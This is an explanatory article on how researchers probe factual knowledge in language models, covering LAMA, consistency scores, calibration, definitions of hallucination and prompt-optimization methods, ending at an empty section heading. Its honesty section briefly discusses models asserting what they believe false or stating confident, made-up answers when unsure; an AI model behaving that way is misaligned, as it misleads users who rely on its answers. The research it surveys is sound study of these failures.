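# Hallucination and factual inconsistency in language models: from knowledge-base probes to consistency training

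## What it means for a language model to know a fact, make one up or contradict itself

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words, given other words around them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. These models learn from text that contains many facts, so a model can often correctly finish a sentence about a capital city or a medieval poet even though nobody entered that fact by hand. The same model may finish the next sentence wrongly but just as fluently, or get a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Since 2019, researchers have tested what models know by asking for single facts, rewording the question and checking whether the answers agree. Later work tries to train models to give consistent answers.

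Much of the vocabulary in this field, including "know", "believe", "guess" and "lie", comes from talk about people, and these words are easy to confuse. Each has one or more narrower technical meanings, and a model can fit one of these meanings without fitting another, even for a very simple fact.

### Predicting words

Take an invented fact: the botanist Marta Velden died in Ghent, a city in Belgium. Suppose a model has processed the words "Marta Velden died in" and must supply the next one. It computes a score for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a piece of one) and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion, called softmax, gives word $i$ with score $z_i$ the probability

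$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the result is 0.30 for "Ghent", 0.20 for "Antwerp", 0.10 for "Bruges", and 0.40 spread over everything else, including "poverty" and "1911". Those last two are also good continuations, because Velden may well have died in poverty and in 1911, and nothing in the task so far requires the answer to be a city.

A model of this kind, such as those in the GPT family, works from left to right: it predicts each word from the words before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write as

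$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1)$$

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced a masked model, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides. During training, they picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, replaced most of these with a marker, and had the model restore the originals. The model estimates $p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \dots, w_N)$. In "Marta Velden died in ___, Belgium", a masked model can use "Belgium" to rule out Paris, while a left-to-right model has to fill the gap before it reaches that word. When the gap is at the end of the sentence, the two models have nearly the same information.

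Both kinds of model are first pretrained to predict words in a large body of ordinary text, which for BERT was English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained parameters (the numbers inside the network that training changes) using labelled examples of a particular task. Chatbots go through a more elaborate second stage, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls post-training. This stage often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly.

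The pretraining objective does not measure truth. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the objective rewards a plausible continuation, and when the model does not have the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking.

### Triples and blanks

A knowledge base stores the fact about Velden as a triple of subject, relation and object, (Marta Velden, died in, Ghent). *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) describes a well-known example, Wikidata, the public database that volunteers build alongside Wikipedia. Most large knowledge bases have a schema, a set of hand-written rules that fixes which kinds of things and relations may occur. A user who asks for (Marta Velden, died in, X) gets Ghent, or gets nothing if nobody has entered the fact. A language model, by contrast, produces a probability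 for every city even when a user asks where a botanist died who appears nowhere in its training text.

To ask a model about a fact, researchers turn the triple into a sentence with the object missing, such as "Marta Velden died in ___." This is called a cloze query, after a fill-in-the-blank procedure that Taylor published in 1953. A test made of such queries is a knowledge probe, as long as nobody first trains the model on the answers. Otherwise, a correct answer might come from that training rather than from pretraining.

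"Poverty" is still a problem because it fills the blank as well as any city does. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by restricting the model's answers to the objects that the knowledge base lists for the relation. If those are Ghent, Antwerp and Bruges, we divide their probabilities above by their total, 0.60, which gives one half for Ghent, one third for Antwerp and one sixth for Bruges. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test easier than free answering.

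### False answers and unstable answers

Suppose researchers ask for the same fact in four wordings: "Marta Velden died in ___", "The city where Marta Velden died is ___", "Marta Velden's place of death is ___" and "Marta Velden spent her last day in ___". One model returns Antwerp every time, so it is consistent but wrong. Another returns Ghent, the correct answer, for the first wording and Antwerp for the other three. A tester who used only the first wording would record a correct answer for the second model and miss the inconsistency.

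A model is consistent when it gives the same or logically compatible answers to inputs that should receive them, whether or not the answers are true. Elazar and colleagues define consistency this way for paraphrases and measure correctness separately. Their consistency score is the share of pairs of wordings on which the model's answers match. With $n$ wordings there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so four wordings give six. The always-Antwerp model's answers match on all six pairs, so it scores 100% even though it never gives the right answer. The other model's answers match only on the three pairs that leave out the first wording, so it scores 50%. Elazar and colleagues add a stricter measure that gives credit for a fact only when every wording yields the correct object, and both models score zero on it.

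In principle, two answers can be consistent without being identical, as "Ghent" and "Belgium" are. Relations with several right answers are harder to score. If Velden spoke both Dutch and French, a model that names Dutch under one wording and French under another has not contradicted itself, so Elazar and colleagues leave such relations out of the consistency score. A model can also contradict itself across answers to different questions. For example, it might complete one sentence with "Ghent" and also affirm that Velden never set foot in Belgium, a contradiction that no set of paraphrases would reveal.

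### Guesses, confidence and abstention

A guess is harder to spot because the answer alone looks like any other. Suppose the rescaled probabilities were 0.36 for Ghent, 0.34 for Antwerp and 0.30 for Bruges, and the model prints "Marta Velden died in Ghent." The sentence is true and expresses no doubt, even though the model gave the three cities nearly equal probabilities.

Ideally, a language model would show how confident it is in each answer, and that confidence would match how often it is right. This match is called calibration. The confidence can be a number that researchers compute from the model's probabilities, or a phrase in the answer itself, such as "I'm 70% sure". If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, and it differs from accuracy. A model that is right a third of the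 time and attaches a confidence of one third to each answer is well calibrated but not very useful as a source of facts.

A model can abstain instead of guessing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, with a plain "I don't know" at one end and hedged or self-contradictory replies ("I can't say, but I suppose it might be...") counting as partial abstention. The definition also covers refusals on grounds of harm, but abstention for lack of knowledge is the kind relevant to what a model knows. A designer could have the model abstain whenever its top candidate has less than, say, 75% probability. The model would then abstain in the Velden example. Whether such a rule helps depends on calibration, since a model with 95% confidence in its wrong answers would still give them.

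### What "hallucination" covers

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception without a matching stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) justifies borrowing the word by comparing hallucinated text, which looks well grounded, to an unreal perception that feels real. It defines hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. This definition suits the tasks for which researchers first used the term. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original, to automatic summarization.

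In summarization, a true statement can count as a hallucination under this definition. Suppose an obituary of Velden omits her place of death, and a model's summary correctly adds that she died in Ghent. The addition is a hallucination because the obituary does not support it. Researchers call it *extrinsic*, meaning that the source can't confirm it, while a statement that contradicts the source is *intrinsic*. As models began answering questions without a source document, "hallucination" gradually came to mean plausible falsehoods in general, which is how Kalai and colleagues use it. They also apply "extrinsic" to statements that contradict the training data or external reality, so the term now has two different meanings.

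Some researchers want to keep hallucination and factual error apart. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes over a similar distinction from Augenstein and colleagues: factuality needs a check against the outside world, whereas hallucination only needs a check against the evidence that the model was supposed to use. If the training text itself places Velden's death in Antwerp, a model that repeats this has made a factual error, and on the narrower view it has not hallucinated. (False answers that a model gives because they are likely in human text are called imitative falsehoods.)

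Liu and colleagues propose to settle the matter by stating explicitly what an output is judged against. In their example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and replies that a fictional character has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while someone who studies open-ended question answering might not. Under their definition, an evaluator first specifies a reference world (a document, a database or the real world), the part of it relevant to the input, and a rule for which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim in the output is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims do not count, so this definition is narrower than those that include unsupported statements. In the obituary case, "in Ghent"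 would be unknown if the obituary is the whole reference world, and true if the reference world is the real world.

The disagreement affects what researchers measure. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reviewed 91 papers on hallucination in text from five leading conferences and found that only 35% define it, even nominally, as confident or plausible error, as distinct from expressed uncertainty. Measurements can therefore count a guess the model flagged as uncertain the same way as one it gave without warning.

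### Truthfulness, honesty and belief

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means not asserting what is false, from honesty, which means not asserting what the system believes to be false. An honest system is also truthful if it is undeluded, meaning that it has no false beliefs.

A model can be truthful or honest without being both. Suppose Velden died in Ghent, but a model believes, by whatever test of belief one accepts, that the answer is Antwerp. If it answers "Antwerp", it is honest but untruthful. If it was trained to answer "Ghent" regardless of what it believes, its answer is true but dishonest. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish honesty, as this second case shows, even if it sounds contrived.

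A system that never asserts anything passes both tests trivially. Evans writes in an Alignment Forum post that a truthful system need not be knowledgeable and may decline to answer, but that it is most useful when it is also knowledgeable and candid. A model that stays silent asserts nothing, but one that believes Velden died in Ghent and answers "I don't know" has asserted something about itself that it believes to be false.

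The word "lie" needs the most care because its definitions differ. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a lie in its 2025 work on honesty as a statement the model believes to be false, and notes that the everyday meaning typically includes an intent to deceive. *Truthful AI* uses the word for falsehoods that are "actively selected for". This definition depends on the process that shaped the system, not on what the system believes. In this sense, a model could "lie" about Velden without believing anything about her if its training rewarded the false answer.

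To check whether an answer is truthful, we compare it with the world, and for Velden a death certificate would be enough. Checking whether it is honestRequires comparing it with what the model believes, which no document records. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal definition, on which a model believes a proposition if it assigns it high confidence relative to the alternatives (Ghent against other cities, not against "poverty"). The paper also formalizes a more demanding notion, drawing on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that no belief can be held in isolation. It requires the model to believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that rules it out.

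Unstable answers are a problem for both definitions. If one wording of a question yields Ghent with high confidence and another yields Antwerp, the model has two incompatible beliefs under the minimal definition and neither belief under the demanding one. Under the demanding definition, the answer "Antwerp" is false but can't be a lie, because the model has no belief for it to contradict. Some degree of consistency therefore seems necessary before we can ask whether a model is honest, though it isn't sufficient, as the always-Antwerp model shows.

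### When does a model know?

The early probes used a working definition that set these difficulties aside. Petroni and colleagues, who built LAMA, the first widely used probe of this kind, count a model as knowing a fact if it can correctly fill in the blank in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. This definition is useful because researchers can apply it to thousands of facts. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey published five years later, still counts a piece of knowledge as mastered if the model correctly answers the corresponding question.

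Petroni and colleagues knew that the choice of sentence affects the outcome. They argued that a probe with one hand-written sentence per relation therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better sentence might bring out more. They compared this with a knowledge base, which returns a fact only when queried with the exact name of the relation. The argument accounts for facts that a clumsy wording conceals, but not for blanks that the model fills correctly for a bad reason. A model that answers "Ghent" for every Belgian botanist will be right about Velden, and counting this as knowledge inflates the estimate. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that a good score may reflect which names tend to occur together in the training text.

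Fierro and colleagues list what else the definition leaves open. Must the model get every paraphrase right, or is one enough? (In the early probes, one is enough.) Must it get related facts right as well? They ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. And does a lucky guess count? Philosophers have mostly thought not, for differing reasons, and the five accounts of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues adapt from them would set rather different tests for Velden:

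- If knowledge is true belief in Sartwell's sense, the model must choose Ghent, accept that Velden died in Belgium, and affirm nothing incompatible with either.
- If knowledge also needs justification, the model must be able to supply some rationale, such as a source or a chain of reasoning. Here the demand for coherence with other beliefs is weaker.
- If knowledge is basic and has no analysis in terms of belief, the question is whether the fact sits in some identifiable store inside the model. Fierro and colleagues know of nobody who has found one.
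- If knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, "Ghent" must result from a process that aims at the truth, so a tester would have to tell recall from guessing inside the network.
- If knowledge is belief that leads to correct predictions, the model must probably get the relevant consequences right, and only those.

In their view, most probing work loosely follows the first or last of these accounts without testing the consequences either one requires. As Safavi and Koutra had noticed three years earlier, the practical result is that researchers each decide for themselves what a pretrained model should "know" and so disagree about whether it does.

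## Testing recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) tests language models on about 51,000 facts. Petroni and colleagues' working definition is that a model knows a fact if it fills in the blank correctly. At the time, the rival way to build a knowledge base automatically was to use a program to extract triples from text. Petroni and colleagues wanted to compare this method with a language model that had not been fine-tuned.

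### From a database entry to a score

LAMA takes its facts from four sources. Google-RE contains facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia, and LAMA uses three of its relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death. T-REx, by far the largest source, matches Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences that express them. LAMA uses 41 of its relations, with at most 1,000 facts each. ConceptNet supplies common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly". Petroni and colleagues also chose 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and rewrote them by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___."

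The test uses one handwritten template per relation for Google-RE and T-REx, such as "[S] was born in [O]". The subject replaces [S], and [O] stays blank. ConceptNet facts already come with sentences, so the test hides the object in them.

Every answer has to be a single token, because longer answers would need a search procedure whose settings would partly determine the scores. ELMo's vocabulary has about 800,000 tokens and BERT's about 30,000, which makes it harder for ELMo to rank the right token first. Petroni and colleagues therefore had all models rank the same list of roughly 21,000 tokens that all their vocabularies share.

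The score is called precision at $k$, or P@$k$. For a single fact it is 1 if the right object is among the model's top $k$ tokens and 0 if it isn't. For a relation $r$ with a set of facts $F_r$,

$$\text{P@}k(r) = \frac{1}{|F_r|} \sum_{(s,r,o) \in F_r} \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{rank}(o) \le k]$$

LAMA then averages over relations, so a relation with a hundred facts counts as much as one with a thousand. If a query has several correct answers on record, the scorer first removes all of them except the one being tested from the ranked list, so that they can't lower its rank.

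One query from the paper asks where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born. BERT-large, the bigger of the two BERT models in the study, ranked Rome first with a log probability of −1.8, then Florence (−1.8), Naples (−1.9), Milan (−2.4) and Bologna (−2.5). If these are natural logarithms, $e^{-1.8} \approx 0.17$, so Rome and Florence each get about 17%, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. All five cities would be sensible guesses for anyone with an Italian name. The right answer is Florence, which ranked second although its log probability rounds to the same value as Rome's, so the fact scores 0 at $k = 1$ and 1 at $k = 2$.

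The scoring can also be harsh. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third. Only "dog" counts.

### BERT-large and its baselines

Petroni and colleagues compared the models with two baselines on the triples. One always guesses the objects that occur most often for a given relation. It takes these frequencies from the test data, so its score is the best that a fixed guess could achieve.

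The second is a relation extractor, a program trained to pull triples out of sentences. Petroni and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia sentences that express the test facts. It also had to identify which entity each name referred to, and when it did this by simple string matching, it scored only 6.1% on T-REx. They therefore also ran it with an "oracle" for this step. If the extractor found any triple with the right relation in the sentence, the oracle let it return the right object, even if it had extracted the wrong subject or object.

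| Facts (P@1, %) | Frequent objects | Extractor with oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all relations | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |

On T-REx as a whole, BERT-large came within 1.5 points of a system that was given the relevant sentence and generous help in reading it. Its accuracy varied widely between relations, however. In one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, a fixed guess is nearly useless, so BERT-large's score of 74.5% is good evidence that it had stored something specific, although this category covers only two relations and 937 facts. In many-to-many relations, such as which countries border each other, it beat the fixed guess by just over two points. On dates of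 birth, it scored 1.4%, slightly below the fixed guess at 1.9%.

On the SQuAD questions, Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia and then extracts an answer with a reading model trained on SQuAD. DrQA ranked the right answer first 37.5% of the time, and BERT-large 17.4%. The right answer was in DrQA's top ten 63.5% of the time and in BERT-large's 57.1%, a gap that Petroni and colleagues call remarkably small. Allowing ten answers is lenient, though, since a list of ten can include every continent when the answer is a continent.

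### Is the score really a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues based their lower-bound argument on tests of other templates. For some relations, they found templates that worked better than the one they had used, and others that worked worse. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) makes the same argument about a far larger extraction of facts from a chatbot-era model.

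Correct guesses could undermine this bound considerably. Suppose that BERT-large recalls a share $s$ of the T-REx facts and guesses the rest with success rate $g$. Its score is then $s + (1-s)g$. If its guesses were as good as the frequency baseline, with $g = 0.22$, a score of 0.323 would require $s$ to be only about 0.13. This calculation is crude because BERT-large had no access to the test frequencies and the baseline varies a lot between relations. Still, 32.3% could overstate the share of facts that BERT-large recalled with this template, even if a better template would have let it recall more.

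The paper's warning about names that tend to occur together applies to the Google-RE facts because BERT had probably processed the Wikipedia sentences they came from. Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT-large did better on T-REx when the object was frequent in its training text, but the subject's frequency made no such difference. If the model were looking up what it had learned about a particular person, one would expect the subject's frequency to matter, with or without the object's. Other researchers soon searched for better prompts and tested models without the clues that make guessing easy.

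### Questions without a template

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested whether a model could answer ordinary questions without consulting any source, which they called closed-book question answering. They used T5, a Google model pretrained to restore missing stretches of text, so it can write answers of any length. They fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs and tested it on other questions. Because of the fine-tuning, this isn't strictly a knowledge probe.

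Larger versions of T5 answered more questions correctly. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. It reached 60.5% when Roberts and colleagues first gave the largest model extra pretraining on sentences with names and dates blanked out. On WebQuestions, a set of web queries, their best variant scored 42.8%, just above the 42.4% of the best system that could look up information. On Natural Questions, another set of web queries, it scored 35.2%, below the best lookup system's 41.5%.

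These scores were too low because, as with "dogs" in LAMA, the scorer marked some acceptable answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 Natural Questions answers that the automatic scorer had marked wrong and found that only 62% actually were. Twenty differed from the expected answer only in phrasing ("Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew"), another twenty were right answers missing from the key, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to. Correcting for these problems raised the score from the mid-thirties to 57.8%. Roberts and colleagues also remarked that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure", and that nobody can tell from an answer where it came from.

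*NanoKnow* (2026) checked which questions had answers in the pretraining text of nanochat, a family of small models, and then tested the models. Accuracy again rose with size, and at every size the models did better on questions whose answers were in that text, as one would expect if the answers come from memory.

### Adding helpful and misleading text

If a prompt contains other text besides the query, a correct answer may come from reading and not from recall. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, measured how much this matters. They put four kinds of text alongside the LAMA queries for BERT-large:

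- The Wikipedia snippet that belongs to the fact raised average P@1 from 30.5% to 63.6%.
- A paragraph found by DrQA's search component raised it to 42.8%, well above the 27.2% of DrQA itself.
- Five sentences written by another language model lowered it slightly, to 29.0%.
- A snippet about a different subject, with a different answer to the same kind of question, lowered it only to 30.0%.

BERT-large completed "Allan Sandage works in the field of ___" with "engineering" when it had no context. It answered correctly, with "astronomy", when given a retrieved paragraph about variable stars in the Triangulum Galaxy. It answered "finance" when given rambling generated text about his working hours and pay.

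The loss from misleading snippets was only 0.5 points when a separator marked where the query ended and the snippet began, but 12.4 points without one. Petroni and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from BERT's pretraining, which also taught it to predict whether one passage follows another. BERT classified only 10–14% of the misleading snippets as continuations of the query, compared with at least 95% of the generated ones. RoBERTa, a similar model without this training, was easier to mislead.

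Later work had more success with generated text. *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering* reported in 2022 that a model's TriviaQA score rose from 55.3% to 68.6% when it wrote relevant background before answering, slightly above the 68.0% of methods that look up information. Since the background came from the same model, this suggests that the model had not used all of its knowledge when asked directly.

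### Longer answers and several templates

The single-token rule excludes many facts. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR* that RoBERTa's tokenizer splits 88% of the names of UN member countries into more than one token. The answers that remain tend to be common words and well-known places.

*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) does not limit answers to a single token. It covers 234 Wikidata relations, includes numbers such as years of birth, accepts alternative names ("USA" for "United States of America") and allows up to ten correct answers per question. It is meant for left-to-right models, so each prompt shows a few solved examples before the test question. If Wikidata lists five languages for Natalie Portman and a model names four, three of them correctly, its precision is 75% (three of four) and its recall is 60% (three of five). The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

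OPT-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. Restricting KAMEL to the relations it shares with LAMA raised the score only to 24.0%, so the wider range of relations explains only part of the drop. KAMEL also includes questions about obscure subjects, such as small municipalities and their neighbors. The model's guesses at years of birth were off by 59 years on average. It scored 91.6% on naming the continent, but largely because many of the places in that relation are in Antarctica.

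LAMA's answers are unevenly distributed, with Antarctica the answer to 72% of its continent queries. BEAR avoids this by making each possible answer to a relation equally common. It also lets researchers compare masked and left-to-right models on equal terms. The method fills the template with each candidate in turn, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence, and picks the sentence with the highest total. For masked models, it approximates this total by hiding tokens one at a time. Because the method scores whole sentences, it can compare names of different lengths. In the paper's example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2 and the version with Bandar Seri Begawan scores −7.1.

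BEAR has 7,731 facts, with about 23 candidate answers for most relations and three templates for each relation. Choosing at random would score 4.7%. BERT-large scored 19.9%, and Llama-2-13b, the best of 22 models, scored 66.9%. When Wiland and colleagues changed the template for capitals from "The capital of [X] is [Y]" to "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", the smaller BERT model's accuracy fell by roughly 80%, while the Llama 2 models showed no drop.

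### Probes of current models

Researchers still use LAMA's facts. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) takes eight many-to-one relations from LAMA's T-REx subset, so that each query has one right answer, and varies how much information about the subject the prompt includes. However, the answer keys may be unreliable. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found enough errors in Wikidata to switch to YAGO, a knowledge base whose logical rules exclude about 28% of Wikidata's triples.

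A bigger change is to ask about each fact in many ways and separate storage from access. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions for each. To test whether a model has stored a fact, or "encodes" it, they show it the original Wikipedia text up to the missing name and have it either continue the sentence or answer a question. To test whether the model knows the fact, they ask four questions without this help. Two run in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model answers each question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, the two definitions are

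$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains the two questions with the Wikipedia text and $Q_f$ the four without it. One success is enough for encoding, but knowledge requires success on all four questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting models write out intermediate steps first, which the paper calls thinking, recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. This supports the old suspicion that a single question misses much of what a model has stored. The encoding figure is probably somewhat too high, since about a hundred words of context can help a model infer a name as well as remember it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude names that were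 easy to guess and did not allow thinking in this part of the test.

*LLMpedia* (2026) objects that LAMA and its successors measure only what the experimenter thought to ask. Some researchers instead have the model list facts about a subject as triples, ask it about any new names among the objects, and repeat. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a crawl of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that began with the engineer Vannevar Bush and collected 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, did the same with GPT-4.1 for $14,000. The latest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), is smaller, with 38.4 million triples, but identifies which entity each name refers to.

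A crawl has no reference answers, so these collections show what a model asserts but not how much of it is true. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) checks this by asking a model for everything it can state about a subject and comparing its statements with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these texts support, and recall is the share of the facts in the texts that the model stated.

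GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of 20 models, 0.378, with a precision of 67.1% and a recall of 26.4%. GPT-5 Nano reached 82.7% precision by stating little, but its recall was 8.9%. No model's recall exceeded 35%. Neither precision nor recall directly measures what a model knows. Twenty documents contain only 41% of the information in a set of 200, so they can easily lack support for a true statement. A model may also leave out a fact that it would have supplied if asked.

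## Right answers from prompt wording and surface cues

A clumsy handwritten prompt can make a LAMA score too low by failing to elicit facts the model has stored, while a cue in the prompt or in a name can make it too high. Researchers who tried to raise the lower bound that Petroni and colleagues reported soon found that such cues could inflate scores.

### Searching for better prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, reasoned that a model may have learned a fact from sentences that look nothing like LAMA's template. BERT ranked Intel first for "DirectX is developed by ___" but ranked the correct answer, Microsoft, first for "___ released the DirectX".

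They collected candidate prompts by mining and by paraphrasing. To mine prompts, they searched Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple. The words between the two names become the prompt, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "[X] was born in [Y]". In a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris", the important word, "capital", comes before both names, so they analyzed the grammar to extract the right phrase. To paraphrase a prompt, they machine-translated it into German and back, and kept the versions that were most probable over the round trip.

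They then used a separate set of facts to pick the best prompt for each relation, or to learn how to combine many prompts. In the combined version, a candidate answer $y$ for subject $x$ gets the score

$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log p(y \mid x, t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th prompt and the learned weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The best single prompts raised BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4% on LAMA's T-REx facts, and the combination raised it to 43.9%. The smaller BERT-base went from 31.1% to 34.1% and 39.6%.

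Some of the handwritten prompts were poor. Replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]" raised accuracy by 60 points, and changing "plays in [Y] position" to "plays at [Y] position" raised it by 23. More recently, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested hundreds of thousands of prompt variations on 120 tasks with five models, and found that particular kinds of rewording, such as changes to word forms, can bring significant gains. Those tasks include summarization and dialogue, so the result isn't specifically about recalling facts.

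*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses prompts that need not be proper English. Each consists of the subject, a few "trigger" tokens and the blank. A search chooses the trigger tokens, starting from placeholders. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements for a token would most increase the probability of the right answers on a set of training facts, then tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. For the position that an athlete plays, the search produced "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive ___". BERT-base reached 43.3% with such prompts, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

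Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went one step further with a method called OptiPrompt, which doesn't use words at all. A language model converts each input token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base. OptiPrompt adjusts these numbers directly and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. For each relation $r$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

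where $D_r$ is a set of training pairs of subject and object, and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with subject $s$ filled in. BERT-base then scored 48.6%, compared with 42.2% when Zhong and colleagues ran AutoPrompt's published prompts on the same test.

### What a trained prompt learns by itself

All three methods learn from facts about subjects that don't appear in the test, but Zhong and colleagues found that these facts can still help predict the test answers. A rule that always gives the most common training answer for a relation scored 17.3% on LAMA without any language model. A simple classifier that links words in the subject's name to answers scored 24.6%. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

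Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts can pick up such patterns by training OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's architecture but with all its parameters set to random values. This network had learned nothing from text, so any correct answers had to come from training the prompt. It got 19.9% of the facts right, while pretrained BERT-base got 50.8% on the same slightly reduced test set. The random network got nearly all of its correct answers by giving the most common answer for the relation.

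AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, probably because its search is harder there. But with the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", produced "bishop" for every person in LAMA's questions about positions. Shin and colleagues had banned proper nouns and correct answers from the prompts to prevent this sort of cheating, and they acknowledged that their prompts often just made the majority answer more likely. Even adding one word can have this effect. When Jiang and colleagues' method changed "[X] has the position of ___" to "[X] has the position of a ___", BERT's rate of answering "bishop" rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true share of 27.3%.

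Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 could undercount the facts BERT has stored, because it may have stored some that the random network also predicted correctly. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if the simple classifier, or a BERT with random parameters or random input vectors, can predict it after training on the other facts.

| BERT-base accuracy (%) | Handwritten | Jiang and colleagues, single prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
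|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard facts | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All facts | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence that the handwritten prompts had understated what the model knew, although the hard facts may contain patterns that the classifiers missed. On one-to-one relations, where common answers are little help, the handwritten prompts scored 68.0%, higher than the trained prompts from OptiPrompt (59.6%) and AutoPrompt (58.0%).

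Jiang and colleagues had already noticed the problem with common answers, so they also calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results. This keeps a model from scoring well by always saying "French" on a relation where most answers are "French". On this measure, their combined prompts raised BERT-base from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half the gain on the ordinary score. *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of factual probing, still described it as unclear whether optimized prompts retrieve knowledge or add it.

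### Names that give the answer away

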